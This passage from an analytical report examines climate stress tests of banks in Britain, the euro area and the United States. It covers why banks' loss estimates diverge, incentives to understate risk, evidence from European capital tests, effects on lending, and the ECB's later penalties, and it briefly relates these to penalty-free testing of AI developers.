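The true loss cancels out when one bank's estimate is subtracted from another's. A gap of £10 million could arise whether the true loss was £1 million or £100 million, so the gap measures how much the banks' methods differ, not how risky the loan is. Any error the banks share also cancels out, so their estimates can be close together even if every method is wrong. A wide spread does prove that at least one method is badly wrong.

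The Bank of England's staff came close to making this separation for life insurers, whose projected investment losses varied widely. The staff applied one method to every insurer's portfolio and got a narrower range. They concluded that differences in how risky the insurers' assets were explained some, but not all, of the original variation. The rest must have come from how the insurers calculated their losses.

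### Why a capital requirement could not rest on such figures

Suppose four banks have each lent £1 billion to the same company on the same terms, and a supervisor asks them how much they would lose if the carbon price rose sharply.

| Bank | Estimated loss rate | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | £5 million |
| B | 1% | £10 million |
| C | 2% | £20 million |
| D | 5% | £50 million |

If the supervisor makes each bank hold capital equal to its own estimate, Bank D must hold ten times as much as Bank A against an identical loan. Bank D may have done more careful work, as the British insurers with higher estimates often had. It could hold £45 million less capital by switching to Bank A's model, without making the loan any safer.

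The supervisor could instead set one figure for every bank. The average of the four estimates is £21.25 million, the median is £15 million, and the highest is £50 million. The banks' answers don't show which of these to use. The average also depends on who takes part. If Bank D leaves the exercise, it falls to about £11.7 million, even though the borrower hasn't changed. And if the true loss would be £30 million, a requirement based on the average would be too low for all four banks.

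A supervisor could still use these answers. It could ask Banks A and D to explain theirs, find out that one had assumed the company could pass the whole carbon price on to its customers and the other that it could pass on none, and collect evidence on that point. The Bank of England listed considering how far a company can raise its prices among its examples of good practice. Once the supervisor had settled what banks should assume, their next estimates would be more comparable, and a rule based on them would be less arbitrary.

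### The loss totals

The exercises also produced headline loss estimates. In Britain, firms' projected losses were equivalent to cutting annual profits by an average of around 10-15%. Late Action was the most costly scenario for banks, adding about £110 billion of loan losses over 30 years. The ECB reported combined losses of around €70 billion for 41 banks from the sudden rise in the carbon price, the flood, and the drought and heatwave.

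The Bank of England gave reasons why the projected losses could be too high or too low. The fixed balance sheets tended to overstate losses, but the exercise left out trading losses and other potentially large risks, such as the effect of changing death rates on life insurers. Staff also thought that some of the projections were too low. Correcting certain gaps in banks' models could raise corporate loan losses in No Additional Action by 40%, and life insurers' investment losses could be around 50% higher than submitted in Late Action and No Additional Action. The timing of losses was also uncertain, which matters because a bank can absorb a loss more easily over 30 years than if much of it arrives within five, as it did in Late Action.

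The ECB was firmer about the direction of the error and said that €70 billion "significantly understates the actual risk". It blamed the narrow coverage, the lack of a recession, the absence of supervisory adjustments, and the banks' early-stage data and models, which captured climate factors only in a rudimentary way. Some errors may have gone the other way. For example, most banks left insurance and public disaster relief out of their drought projections, which probably made the projected losses too high. The ECB described the 30-year projections as a guide to the "direction of travel" and not a robust measure.

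The Federal Reserve reported average changes in the chance of default, not a total loss. Supervisors had not independently verified these figures, and the Federal Reserve warned that banks' approaches varied too much for easy comparison or aggregation. It left one of the six banks out of the physical-risk averages because that bank's method was too different. In the harshest version of the north-eastern hurricane, the average chance of default rose by about 0.4 percentage points for commercial property loans and 0.1 for home loans. In the harshest version of the disasters that banks chose themselves, it rose by about 2.6 and 1.1 points.

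The authorities were more confident about which loans were most at risk. British banks projected the highest loss rates on mining, manufacturing, transport, and wholesale and retail trade, and insurers expected heavy investment losses in similar industries. But the Bank of England had given firms a path for each industry's output, which weakens this agreement as evidence. Firms that followed those paths would tend to rank the industries similarly even if their models were poor.

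### What the exercises could not reveal

A single exercise could not show whether firms would improve; that would take a later check. In the ECB's exercise, about 40% of banks reported having a climate stress-testing framework. In a 2021 review, only about 25% had carried out even a one-off climate analysis, and 13% had begun to include climate risk in regular stress tests. The ECB suggested that the exercise might have contributed to the change, but the 2021 questions were different and it called the comparison only indicative. More than half of the banks without a framework said they would need at least one to three years to build one.

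The Bank of England expected that differences between banks' estimates might narrow as firms learned from the exercise. This would be a good sign if banks had collected better data on their customers, but would mean much less if they had all bought the same vendor's model or moved towards their competitors' figures.

The exercises also could not show whether the risk was small. A low projected loss might mean that a bank's loans were safe, that the scenario was mild, that the exercise excluded the risky loans or that the model left out climate risk. For example, euro-area banks reported very small trading losses from the sudden rise in the carbon price, and the most polluting industries fared about the same as the rest. The ECB took the mild scenario and banks' hedges into account but still suspected that banks had not properly built climate risk into their models.

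The exercises cannot rule out that most companies would repay their loans even if carbon became very expensive, and that the models were right to react so little. Someone who doubts that climate change threatens banks could therefore object that the ECB assumed what it needed to show. But a bank whose model left out climate factors altogether would have reported the same low figure whether the risk was large or small.

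## Whether firms report honestly when nothing is at stake

A bank might also report a low loss to look safe. It has a clear motive to do so in a capital test, where a lower projected loss means a smaller buffer and more money for shareholders. That motive is weaker in an exploratory exercise, because a bank that cannot fail the exercise has less reason to hide that it does not know where its borrowers' factories are.

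The promise of no penalties also removes a reason to work hard. Tracing the emissions of hundreds of corporate customers takes months, and a bank that uses sector averages instead will not be penalised. Because the promise covers only the present exercise, a bank that expects the supervisor to base later rules on what banks reported still has a reason to look safe now.

### The ratchet effect

Economists call this kind of problem the ratchet effect. A factory manager who beats this year's target may earn a bonus but will face a higher target next year. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) describes using current performance to set future targets as an almost universal feature of economic planning. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) shows that factories respond by producing less than they could.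 A planner who cannot commit to a rule for revising targets may have to overpay for output to get factories to reveal their capacity.

In *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, Laffont and Tirole (1988) studied a regulated firm that carries out a similar project in each of two periods. The regulator sees the cost but not how efficient the firm is or how hard it worked. Suppose that, with the same effort, an efficient firm can deliver the project for £90 million and an ordinary firm for £100 million. If the efficient firm delivers at £90 million, the regulator learns that it is efficient and next time pays it only just enough to keep it working. If it works less hard and delivers at £100 million, the regulator mistakes it for an ordinary firm, and next time the firm can meet an ordinary firm's target for the same pay with much less effort.

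Firms are especially tempted to hide a little of their efficiency. A firm working at the level that suits it best loses little now by departing slightly from that level, because the loss grows roughly with the square of the departure, while the later gain grows in direct proportion to it. If the loss were *d*² and the gain *d*, a firm that departed by 0.1 would lose 0.01 and gain 0.1. Laffont and Tirole proved that, when efficiency can take any value in a range, no first-period payment scheme will induce every firm to reveal its true efficiency.

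The problem disappears if the regulator can commit to ignoring what it learns. Laffont and Tirole assumed that it cannot, partly because one administration cannot bind the next. In an exploratory exercise, such a promise would also defeat the purpose, because the supervisor runs the exercise to write better rules. The supervisor can more plausibly promise not to turn a bank's own figure into a capital charge for that bank, which is roughly what the Bank of England and the ECB did.

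In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) found a substantial ratchet effect in a laboratory experiment, but it nearly vanished when they introduced competition in the labour market. A worker who has proved productive can move to another employer, but a bank cannot easily change its supervisor.

A bank may want to hide its skill as well as its risk. After the 2022 exercise, the ECB told banks to keep improving "even in those areas where they have received positive feedback". Supervisors also need the better banks' work as a model for a standard method. A bank that expects this has little to gain from being the first to show that something can be done.

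### A small model of understatement

Suppose a bank is deciding whether to understate its projected loss by one unit. Let *p* be the chance that the results shape later rules, and *k* the cost that those rules would impose on the bank for each unit of risk it reports. Let *q* be the chance that the supervisor detects the understatement, and *f* the penalty or loss of trust that would follow. The bank expects to save *pk* and to lose *qf*, so it understates if

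*pk* > *qf*.

With invented numbers, let *p* = 0.3, *k* = 2, *q* = 0.1 and *f* = 5. The bank expects to save 0.6 and lose 0.5, so it understates. If the supervisor checks more carefully and raises *q* to 0.2, the expected loss rises to 1.0 and the bank reports honestly. The expected saving and loss are equal at *q* = 0.12.

A promise of no consequences changes two of these numbers. If it persuades the bank that later rules are less likely to reflect its answers, *p* might fall to 0.2. The saving would then fall to 0.4, and the bank would report honestly even at the lower level of checking. But if the promise also reduces *f* from 5 to 2, the expected loss falls to 0.2 and the bank understates again. The supervisor would need a detection rate above 20% to keep the bank honest. Checking therefore still matters when there are no formal penalties, and may matter more than when there are.

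A bank's incentive to understate also depends on how the supervisor would set the later rule. If the supervisor based a single requirement for all banks on the average of seven banks' answers, a bank that understated by one unit would lower the average by only a seventh of a unit. With the original numbers, its saving would fall from 0.6 to about 0.09, well below the 0.5 it risks. If all seven understated by one unit together, each would again save 0.6, so averaging would not deter banks that coordinate.

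In the model, a large understatement is assumed to be no easier to detect than a small one. If the chance of detection instead rose by two percentage points with each unit understated, a bank that understated by *x* units would expect to gain 0.6*x* − 0.1*x*², which is highest at *x* = 3. Doubling the rate at which detection rises would halve the understatement to 1.5 units, which may be small enough to pass for an honest difference of opinion.

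None of this deals with effort, because a bank can do careless work and still report the result honestly. To find carelessness, the supervisor has to look at how the bank reached its figure. The Bank of England's request for board papers and records of senior managers' challenges served that purpose.

### Banks' own figures in the European capital tests

The best evidence on understatement comes from the EU-wide stress tests, in which banks run a common scenario through their own models. These tests had consequences. In 2014, banks that fell below the minimum capital ratio had to raise capital. The 2016 test had no pass mark, but supervisors used its results when deciding how much capital to recommend for each bank.

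Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018), in *Modeling Your Stress Away*, examined whether banks had adjusted their models between the two tests to keep losses down. They could not see the models, but the European Banking Authority, which coordinates the tests, had published each bank's projected loss rates by country, year, scenario and type of loan. From these they estimated how strongly each bank's projections reacted to the economy:

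log(*l* / (1 − *l*)) = α + β*F*.

Here *l* is the projected loss rate, and *F* summarizes a country's growth, unemployment and inflation in the scenario. The parameter α is the bank's general level of losses, and β is its sensitivity to the economy. A bank with α = −5 and β = 1, for example, projects a loss rate of 4.7% when *F* = 2. If it lowers β to 0.8, the rate drops to 3.2%, although neither the loans nor the scenario has changed.

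Niepmann and Stebunovs then separated the effect of the new scenario from the effect of the new model. Suppose a bank's 2014 model projects a loss of €600 million in the 2014 scenario and €800 million in the 2016 scenario, while its 2016 model projects €650 million in the 2016 scenario. The new scenario has added €200 million and the new model has removed €150 million. They found that the banks whose losses would have risen most under the new scenario were also those whose model changes reduced losses most. There is no obvious reason why ordinary improvements in modelling would follow that pattern.

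If banks had kept their 2014 models, their losses in the 2016 adverse scenario would have been higher by an average of 1.7% of their core capital. For the ten banks that gained most from changing their models, the average was 15%. Because the test covered only 51 banks, these averages imply that model changes at the other 41 raised losses slightly on balance, so reducing losses by changing models was far from universal.

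Each year's models projected lower losses for that year's loans and scenario than the other year's models did. If banks had honestly projected lower losses because the economy was healthier, the 2016 models should have given lower losses in both years' tests. Investors also seem to have doubted that the banks had become safer. When the results came out, share prices and the cost of insuring against default both rose more at banks whose model changes had reduced projected losses most. Niepmann and Stebunovs concluded that investors expected lower capital requirements rather than lower risk.

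Kok, Müller and Pancaro (2019), in *The disciplining effect of supervisory scrutiny on banks' risk-taking*, repeated the analysis with confidential ECB data on 85 banks. They found the same pattern, including among banks whose individual results supervisors generally did not publish. The pattern also largely held in the banks' original submissions, before supervisors corrected them. They also reported an objection by Francisco Covas of the Bank Policy Institute, an American banking association, that the method ignores each bank's starting default rates. They accepted the point in principle and could not rule out innocent reasons for some of the model changes.

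Other evidence is mixed. According to Niepmann and Stebunovs, the overall accuracy of banks' models stayed about the same between the tests or improved slightly, partly because banks that had underestimated losses most in 2014 corrected their models upwards. Philippon, Pessarossi and Camara had earlier found no sign that the 2014 loss estimates favoured banks of a particular size or type of ownership. But research on the models banks use for everyday capital requirements points more clearly to bias, because researchers can compare those models with what borrowers later did. In Germany, Behn, Haselmann and Vig found that loans made under the model-based approach had higher default rates than other loans, yet banks gave them lower risk weights.

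Some banks probably skewed their figures in their own favor in the capital tests. The 2016 result is more relevant to exploratory exercises because the pattern appeared in a test that no bank could formally fail.

### What supervisory challenge does

In the EU-wide tests, the ECB compares each bank's projections with its own models and with the figures of similar banks. Where a projection differs materially, the ECB sends the bank a "flag", and the bank must "comply or explain" by changing its figure or justifying it with evidence. If the explanation is still not good enough in the third and last round, the bank must adopt the supervisor's view.

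In *The disciplining effect of supervisory scrutiny in the EU-wide stress test*, Kok, Müller and colleagues (2021) studied whether this process affected how much risk banks took afterwards. They compared 63 banks that took part in the 2016 test with 69 that did not, using data from every quarter of 2015 and 2017. They measured risk by the average risk weight on a bank's lending. If this weight is 40%, €100 million of loans counts as €40 million when the supervisor works out how much capital the bank needs.

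The average risk weight fell by 4.2 percentage points more at the tested banks than at the others. Among the tested banks, those that received more flags than the median reduced it by 5.6 points more than the rest, or about 13% of its level before the test. Kok and colleagues found no evidence that increases in recommended capital or the publication of individual results explained the reduction.

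The tested banks were much larger, with average assets of €287 billion against €8.8 billion. When Kok and colleagues progressively removed the largest tested banks and the smallest untested ones, the estimate mostly stayed between 3.0 and 5.5 points, but it lost statistical significance once only the 15 smallest tested banks remained. Manipulation of the risk weights is a less likely explanation, because the result was almost the same for loans whose weights come from regulation rather than a bank's own model. However, the share of bad loans did not change differently in the two groups. In a later version of the study, Kok, Müller and colleagues (2023) added that scrutiny worked only at banks with a strong risk management culture.

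This is evidence that questioning banks about their projections can change what they do, but not direct evidence that it makes the projections honest. A bank could reduce its lending risk and still understate its losses in the next test. Niepmann and Stebunovs offer a hint that questioning may improve honesty, since they found that models improved more at banks with thinner capital, possibly because supervisors had examined those banks harder.

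The ECB could also back its questions with authority over capital. It used projected losses to recommend capital levels, and it considered the quality and punctuality of submissions when setting binding requirements. In the climate exercise, it questioned banks but did not replace their figures with its own. A supervisor that has no authority over capital and cannot replace banks' figures might receive a long explanation and no change in the number. Even with both powers, the ECB (2025) saw reason to monitor how conservative banks' submissions were in its latest capital test, and it made short visits to banks during its review.

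### Shading, poor data or real safety

The climate figures looked low to the supervisors, but that does not show that banks deliberately understated them. In a questionnaire that the ECB scored, banks admitted a good deal that was unflattering. Most said that their stress-testing framework did not include climate risk. Of the minority whose framework did include it, more than half said that the business areas needing customers' climate targets or detailed locations could not get them internally.

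However, a supervisor can check whether a framework exists by asking to see it, and an admission does a bank little harm when most other banks make the same one. The supervisor has no such simple way to check a projected loss. In the model, *q* is high for the questionnaire and close to zero for the projection unless the supervisor makes its own estimate. Banks' honesty about their skills is therefore weak evidence that they report losses honestly.

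The pattern of errors suggests that crude models and missing data are a likelier explanation for most of the low figures than deliberate understatement. Most euro-area banks left insurance and public disaster relief out of their drought projections, which a bank trying to appear safe would hardly have done. A British bank that understated all its figures should have ranked near the bottom for most of the customers it shared with other banks, but the banks' rankings varied from customer to customer. All the banks might still have understated their figures by a similar amount, which a comparison between them would not reveal.

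Supervisors could separate the explanations better with further checks.

| Check | If the bank shades its figures | If its data or models are poor | If its loans are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All banks estimate losses on the same invented loans | Its figure is low | Its figure may be too low or too high | Its figure is close to a sound estimate |
| The supervisor compares the submission with figures the bank uses in its own decisions | The submission is lower | The figures share the same faults, or the bank has no others | The figures agree |
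| The bank replaces proxies with actual customer data | It finds other ways to keep the loss low | The loss may move a long way in either direction | The loss stays low |
| The supervisor repeats the exercise with a harsher scenario | The bank changes its model to offset the increase | The model barely reacts, or reacts erratically | The loss rises only as far as a sound model predicts |

None of these checks is conclusive alone. A bank might assess the invented loans honestly and skew the results only for its own, and so pass the first check. Kok and colleagues note a common suspicion that banks keep one model for the regulator and another for running the business, so the comparison with internal figures could expose such a bank. But a bank may not yet have a second model for a new risk.

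Supervisors could also look at which banks give lower estimates of risk. Niepmann and Stebunovs cite Plosser and Santos's study of American loans shared by several banks. Banks with less capital tended to give lower risk estimates, as one would expect if they were trying to improve their capital ratios. The Bank of England and the Federal Reserve both collected estimates for shared customers and know how much capital each bank holds, so they could make the same comparison for climate risk.

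Niepmann and Stebunovs could study the capital tests because the European Banking Authority had published detailed results for each bank. Individual results from the climate exercises stayed private, which gave banks less reason to distort their figures but meant that only the supervisor could check whether they had.

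## Whether taking part changed how banks lend

Outsiders can study the loans that banks made after the climate exercises, although they cannot check what individual banks told supervisors during them. Such studies matter for the proposal to test AI developers without penalties, because if an exercise by itself makes firms more careful, a supervisor loses less by waiting to introduce binding rules.

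Many banks were reconsidering loans to polluters anyway, so participating banks might have cut such lending after an exercise even if they had not taken part. Researchers therefore use a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in lending among similar banks that did not take part from the change among participants. The result estimates the effect of taking part, provided that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

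Suppose participants cut their lending to high-emission industries from €100 million to €88 million, while other banks cut theirs from €100 million to €95 million. The estimated effect of taking part is the difference between the two cuts, a reduction of €7 million. But if the participants were already planning to withdraw faster than the others, some of that reduction would have happened without the exercise.

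### Less credit for polluting industries

In *Bank lending implications of climate stress tests*, Gschossmann, Kok and De Cicco (2025) applied this method to the ECB's 2022 exercise, using records of individual euro area loans. They found that participants significantly reduced credit to industries with high greenhouse gas emissions, relative to banks that did not take part, even though the exercise had no capital implications and the ECB published no individual results. Smaller borrowers in these industries lost more credit than larger ones.

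Only the banks that had performed best in the exercise made a statistically significant reduction in their lending. Gschossmann and colleagues take this as evidence that banks with more advanced risk management pay more attention to transition risk when they lend. This is plausible, since a bank is more likely to act on a risk it has measured than on one it has guessed. But the ranking comes from the exercise itself, so it does not show whether these banks learned from taking part or were about to cut their lending anyway. The weaker banks may also have made cuts too small or uneven to detect clearly.

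There is less evidence that prices changed. In *Stress Testing European Banks’ Transition Risk and Lending Behavior*, De Bandt, Nefzi and Werner (2026) examined more than two million observations on new loans from AnaCredit, the credit register run by the euro area's central banks. They asked whether participants in the ECB exercise began to charge carbon-intensive companies more, and found that on average they hardly did.

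Participants made two changes that roughly cancelled out in the average. Among their existing customers, they shifted new credit away from the more carbon-intensive companies. They also made prices depend more on emissions for customers who were joining or leaving the bank. A new borrower whose carbon intensity was one standard deviation higher paid about 0.1 percentage points more, or about €1,000 a year on a €1 million loan. Prices changed little for customers who stayed with the same bank.

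These results are fairly fragile. When de Bandt and colleagues accounted for French banks having been through an earlier exercise, the shift among existing customers almost disappeared and the effect on prices shrank. They also had to estimate each company's emissions from its country, industry and size, a method with the same weakness as the sector averages that banks used in the exercise.

Among the participants, the 41 banks that had made full loss projections changed their lending only slightly more than those that had just answered the questionnaire and supplied data. This may be the study's most useful result for a supervisor designing such an exercise, because it suggests that the supervisor's attention changed lending more than the months of modelling did.

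### Larger loans at a higher price

A study of the earlier French exercise found almost the opposite. The French supervisor, the ACPR, ran a pilot from July 2020 to April 2021 in which nine banking groups, holding 85% of French banking assets, estimated their losses in scenarios running to 2050. No bank could fail, and the ACPR published no individual results. Participation was officially voluntary, but *Climate stress tests, bank lending, and the transition to the carbon-neutral economy* (Fuchs, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports that, according to people in the policy community, the nine groups effectively had no choice.

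Fuchs and colleagues studied 1,673 syndicated loans to French companies between 2015 and 2023. A syndicated loan is one that several banks make together, usually to a large company, and the average loan in the sample was $600 million. They compared the banks that took part with other French banks and with foreign banks that lent in France. They also compared loans to companies with above-median emissions against loans to the rest, which removes any change that affected all of a bank's customers equally.

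Suppose participants' loans to high emitters grow by 30% and their loans to low emitters by 10%, a difference of 20 percentage points. At other banks, the figures are 5% and 10%, a difference of minus 5 points. The estimated effect of taking part is then 25 points.

Participants' loans to high emitters became an estimated 38% larger, and the interest margin on them rose by an estimated 8%, or about 16 basis points. On an average loan, the higher margin would cost the borrower an extra $960,000 a year. Participants were also 8 to 9 percentage points more likely to give high emitters a green loan, meaning one that paid for something like wind turbines or that tied the interest rate to the borrower's environmental record. This is a large increase, since only about 10% of all loans in the sample were green.

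The size of the effect on lending is much less certain than its direction. An earlier draft, *Climate stress tests, bank lending, and the transition to the carbon-neutral economy* (Fuchs, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), put the increase in lending at 11% and the increase in the margin at 19 basis points. In the later version, the increase in lending is 38% when companies are classified by total emissions, but 17% when they are classified by emissions relative to their assets. Slides by Fuchs, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) show that the loans went to only 54 companies. If about half of these were high emitters, the result depends on some 27 borrowers, and a few very large loans could change it a lot.

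Fuchs and colleagues argue that participants learned which polluting companies could change and decided to finance them. To test this, they read 2,322 transcripts of banks' conference calls. After the exercise, participants were more likely to mention climate stress tests and conversations with borrowers about the transition, and they discussed carbon emissions more often. This is some evidence that the banks had gathered new information, but a bank that has just been through a climate stress test is bound to mention it more often, and managers choose what to tell investors.

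### What happened to the borrowers

The two versions of the French study give different impressions of what the borrowers did with the money. Fuchs and colleagues described "some improvements in environmental performance" in the abstract of the 2023 draft. High emitters that borrowed from participating banks more often committed to cutting emissions, but they neither reduced their direct emissions nor dropped polluting suppliers.

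The 2024 abstract says that credit from a participant helped borrowers' efforts to improve their environmental performance, and does not mention emissions or suppliers. The main text still reports no improvement in either. It also lists more gains: high emitters became 49 percentage points more likely to have a target for cutting emissions and 23 points more likely to have an emissions policy, and their use of renewable energy rose by 15 points.

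Fuchs and colleagues suggest that emissions take longer to change than policies. That may be true, but a company can easily announce a target, particularly when its lender has started asking for one. The more cautious 2023 abstract summarizes both versions better. The French exercise may have changed how banks lent, but there is no evidence yet that it reduced emissions.

### What French bankers said

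For *Climate stress tests*, Calipel and Fidel (2023) of I4CE, a non-profit research institute that studies climate policy, conducted eight interviews with people in banking and talked to national and European supervisors. By then, French banks had taken part in both the ACPR's pilot and the ECB's exercise.

The exercises clearly affected the banks internally. Because the request came from a supervisor, staff took climate risk more seriously, and managers could justify spending money and assigning people to it. Banks trained their teams, top management became more involved, and the risk, business and social responsibility departments worked together more closely. Some banks also began collecting energy certificates for buildings faster, although others remained reluctant. The supervisors said they had learned about climate risk too.

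However, the banks had not changed their criteria for lending or investing, mainly because they thought the results were too unreliable to guide decisions. According to Calipel and Fidel, the exercises had not changed banks' relationships with their customers on climate issues either. This is hard to reconcile with the conference calls, in which participants reported more conversations with borrowers about the transition.

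Eight interviews could easily miss a change that appears in hundreds of loans, and the loan data continue for several months after the interviews. Bankers may also have ignored the loss figures but still lent differently because they had better data and colleagues who now asked about emissions. The small difference between banks that made projections and banks that only answered the questionnaire fits this explanation.

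### Why one study finds less lending and the other more

Both results could be correct, because the studies cover different borrowers. The euro-area study used detailed records of bank loans and found that small companies lost the most credit, while the French study covered only large companies that could raise hundreds of millions of dollars at a time. A bank might well finance a large cement maker's new low-carbon plant and turn down a small haulage firm with old lorries.

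The studies also measured different things. The French study measured the size of loans that banks made, so it leaves out companies that banks turned away. Its main measure of carbon was a company's total emissions, which tend to rise with size. Some of the 38% may therefore reflect how banks treat very large customers and have little to do with carbon, which would explain why the estimate fell by more than half when Fuchs and colleagues adjusted for assets.

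A relative increase does not necessarily mean that participants lent more than before. If their loans to high emitters stayed at €100 million while other banks' loans fell from €100 million to €72.5 million, participants' lending would be 38% higher than the other banks'. Fuchs and colleagues report that the other banks did reduce credit to these companies. The comparison starts in the third quarter of 2020, during the pandemic, when large French banks may have kept lending to long-standing customers while foreign banks withdrew. Fuchs and colleagues included French banks in the comparison group to guard against this, but the participants held most of the French banking system's assets, so much of the comparison group's lending probably came from foreign banks.

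### Other explanations

The euro-area studies have trouble separating the effect of taking part from the effect of size, because the ECB tested the banks it supervises directly, which are mostly the largest. Large banks are also more likely to face pressure from investors and campaigners over climate change. De Bandt and colleagues point out that some similar banks have different supervisors. French savings banks, for example, belong to a large group that the ECB supervises, while German savings banks mostly come under national supervision. Comparing such banks helps, but a savings bank inside a large group may still have to follow the group's climate policy. The French study is somewhat reassuring on this point, since participants and other banks had treated high and low emitters similarly in the years before the pilot.

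Other climate policies arrived at about the same time. The ECB published its expectations on climate risk in 2020, asked banks to assess themselves against those expectations in early 2021 and sent them individual feedback letters that September. It launched the climate exercise in October. A bank that cut its lending to coal companies in 2022 could have been responding to the letter, the exercise or both. De Bandt and colleagues control for the other measures and argue that the exercise stood out because it made banks analyse their exposures in detail. Even so, nobody can cleanly separate the effects of the letters and the exercise, because they reached many of the same banks a month apart.

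Banks may also have expected stricter rules to follow and started adjusting early. In that case, the exercise changed lending partly because banks expected it to have consequences later.

Difference-in-differences can also overstate the effect when customers switch banks. Suppose a participant refuses a €5 million loan to a polluting company, which then borrows the money from a bank outside the exercise. The participant's lending falls by €5 million and the other bank's rises by the same amount, so the estimated effect is €10 million. But the company's total borrowing hasn't changed, and the risk has moved to a bank that the supervisor did not test.

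### Which banks changed

*Transparency and Real Effects of Climate Stress Tests for Banks* (Bischof, Giese and colleagues, 2025) found signs of such switching. The study compared 55 European banks that took part in British, French or European exercises with 175 that did not, and examined the borrowing of more than 66,000 companies, most of them private. On average, taking part made no difference to what companies borrowed.

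The participants began to publish more about climate risk. Bischof and colleagues checked banks' reports for 35 items that the ECB expects them to disclose. The average participant added about 12, twice as many as other banks, but about half of the participants accounted for the whole difference. The banks that disclosed more tended to be already committed to climate issues, face pressure from investors or have more exposure to the risk. The companies most exposed to climate policy reduced their long-term borrowing from the banks whose disclosure had increased most, while the remaining participants increased their long-term lending.

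This evidence is less direct than evidence from the credit register, because Bischof and colleagues had to infer lending from companies' accounts and lists of their banks. They also sorted banks by how much each bank's disclosure changed around the exercises, so investor pressure might explain both the change in disclosure and the lending.

The French and ECB studies show a similar pattern. The French results came from banks that had signed the UN Principles for Responsible Banking before the pilot, and in the ECB exercise the best performers made the clearest cuts. Many of the same large banks appear in all three studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, it is reasonable to conclude that an exercise without penalties can change what firms do, though probably mostly at firms that were already capable or willing. The banks with the weakest risk management, which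 had the most to learn, seem to have changed their lending least.

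## What followed the exercises in the euro area, Britain and the United States

A supervisor would most want to compel the banks that changed least, and the three authorities differed widely in how far they went to do so. The ECB set deadlines and penalised two banks that missed them. In Britain, the PRA replaced its 2019 expectations with more detailed ones, which are still not rules. The Federal Reserve and two other American agencies issued guidance on climate risk and withdrew it two years later. None of the authorities turned the losses that banks had projected into a capital requirement.

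### How the ECB got from a guide to penalties

When the ECB first raised climate risk with banks in 2019, fewer than a quarter had considered how it affected their risk management, according to Elderson (2025), in *Banks have made good progress in managing climate and nature risks*. In 2020 the ECB published a guide to how it expected banks to manage and disclose climate and environmental risks. The guide was a supervisory expectation, so the ECB could not penalise a bank simply for ignoring it. In 2021, banks assessed themselves against the guide and drew up plans for meeting it.

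Elderson's (2026) lecture, *A central banker's perspective on climate change and nature degradation*, lists two large exercises in 2022, the climate stress test and a thematic review. In the review, supervisors compared each bank's practices with the expectations in the guide. They found that 25% of banks had no relevant practices and another 54% had only basic ones.

In November 2022, the ECB sent every bank it directly supervises a letter with a timetable for that bank. The timetables led up to three deadlines:

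1. By March 2023, banks had to have a sound assessment of which climate and environmental risks were material to them.
2. By the end of 2023, they had to build those risks into their governance, strategy and risk management.
3. By the end of 2024, they had to include the risks in their stress tests and in their own assessments of how much capital they needed.

In a materiality assessment, a bank works out which risks could hurt it enough to matter. A bank with many mortgages in a river valley, for example, would have to find out how many of the homes could flood and roughly how much it would lose if their owners stopped paying. The other two tasks depend on this one, because a bank cannot manage or test a risk it has not noticed.

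The ECB's letters set deadlines for banks but were not legally binding. After the March 2023 deadline, the ECB issued 28 binding decisions that required banks to correct their shortcomings by a new date. In 22 of them, it threatened a periodic penalty payment, which grows each day a bank is late, for up to six months. After the deadline at the end of 2023, it issued only nine more binding decisions.

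By June 2026, the ECB had penalised two banks, ABANCA of Spain and Crédit Agricole of France, according to Neri's *Sui rischi climatici la Banca centrale europea inizia a passare dalle parole* (2026). The Banque de France's *ECB imposes periodic penalty payments on ABANCA* (2025) and a statement by the ECB (2026) give the details.

| | ABANCA | Crédit Agricole |
|---|---|---|
| Date of binding decision | 1 December 2023 | 8 February 2024 |
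| Deadline in the decision | 31 March 2024 | 31 May 2024 |
| Days in breach | 65 | 75 |
| Penalty | €187,650 | €7,551,050 |
| Penalty per day | About €2,900 | About €100,700 |
| Date announced | 10 November 2025 | 13 February 2026 |

The ECB considers how serious a breach was, how long it lasted and the bank's daily turnover, so Crédit Agricole probably paid so much more per day mainly because it is much bigger. *ECB Sanctions for Failure to Comply With Climate Stress Tests* (2026), by the law firm Jones Day, gives a limit of €10,000 a day for such payments. Crédit Agricole's penalty works out at ten times that, so a different limit must have applied.

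Both banks paid penalties for failing to complete an adequate materiality assessment on time. The penalties did not depend on the losses a bank projected in scenarios such as the ECB's flood scenario. According to Jones Day, in climate stress tests generally, the ECB can penalise a bank for withholding information, delivering it late or ignoring a requirement, but does not penalise the result.

The ECB still had to judge the quality of what banks submitted, since a page of generalities handed in on time would not comply. But it could do this without a reliable estimate of losses. For example, an examiner can see that a bank has ignored its mortgages on a flood plain without knowing how much a flood would cost.

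Elderson wrote in July 2025 that only a small number of cases remained in question, so most of the 22 banks that faced possible payments seem to have met their new deadlines. But the process was slow. ABANCA's penalty came five years after the guide and more than 19 months after the deadline in its binding decision, and a bank can still challenge such a penalty before the Court of Justice of the European Union.

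The share of banks with no practices for managing climate and environmental risks fell from 25% in 2022 to 5% at the end of 2024, and the share with leading practices rose from 3% to 56%. These figures make the banks' practices look somewhat better than they were, because the ECB still judged leading practices by its 2022 standard and a bank could qualify by applying a practice to only part of its business. For example, a bank that checked flood risk for its mortgages in one country but ignored it in four others could still have counted as leading.

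Banks made less progress on capital. By July 2025, all had included climate risk in their stress-testing frameworks, but three-quarters did not yet cover every material climate and environmental risk when they assessed their capital needs. Only a third explicitly included climate risk in their capital plans.

### What the stress test added to the thematic review

The climate stress test may have contributed little to the ECB's success in enforcing its expectations. In its statement on Crédit Agricole, the ECB says it ran the stress test in 2022, identified the relevant shortcomings in the thematic review, and sent the letters "in view of the findings". Elderson mentions both exercises as background to the deadlines. The ECB also used the grid from the thematic review to measure how far banks had improved by the end of 2024.

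The duty that ABANCA and Crédit Agricole breached was also more closely related to the thematic review. Supervisors can check a bank's materiality assessment without a common scenario, by reading it and asking how the bank reached its conclusions. If the ECB had run only the thematic review, it could probably have sent much the same letters and imposed the same two penalties.

The stress test was more clearly connected to the requirement that banks include climate risk in their own stress tests by the end of 2024. The share of banks doing so rose from 41% in the exercise's questionnaire to 100%. Banks had been through one such test by then and knew what data and models they needed. But the ECB could also penalise banks that missed the deadline, and many banks were already planning to build a framework, so it is hard to say how much the exercise contributed.

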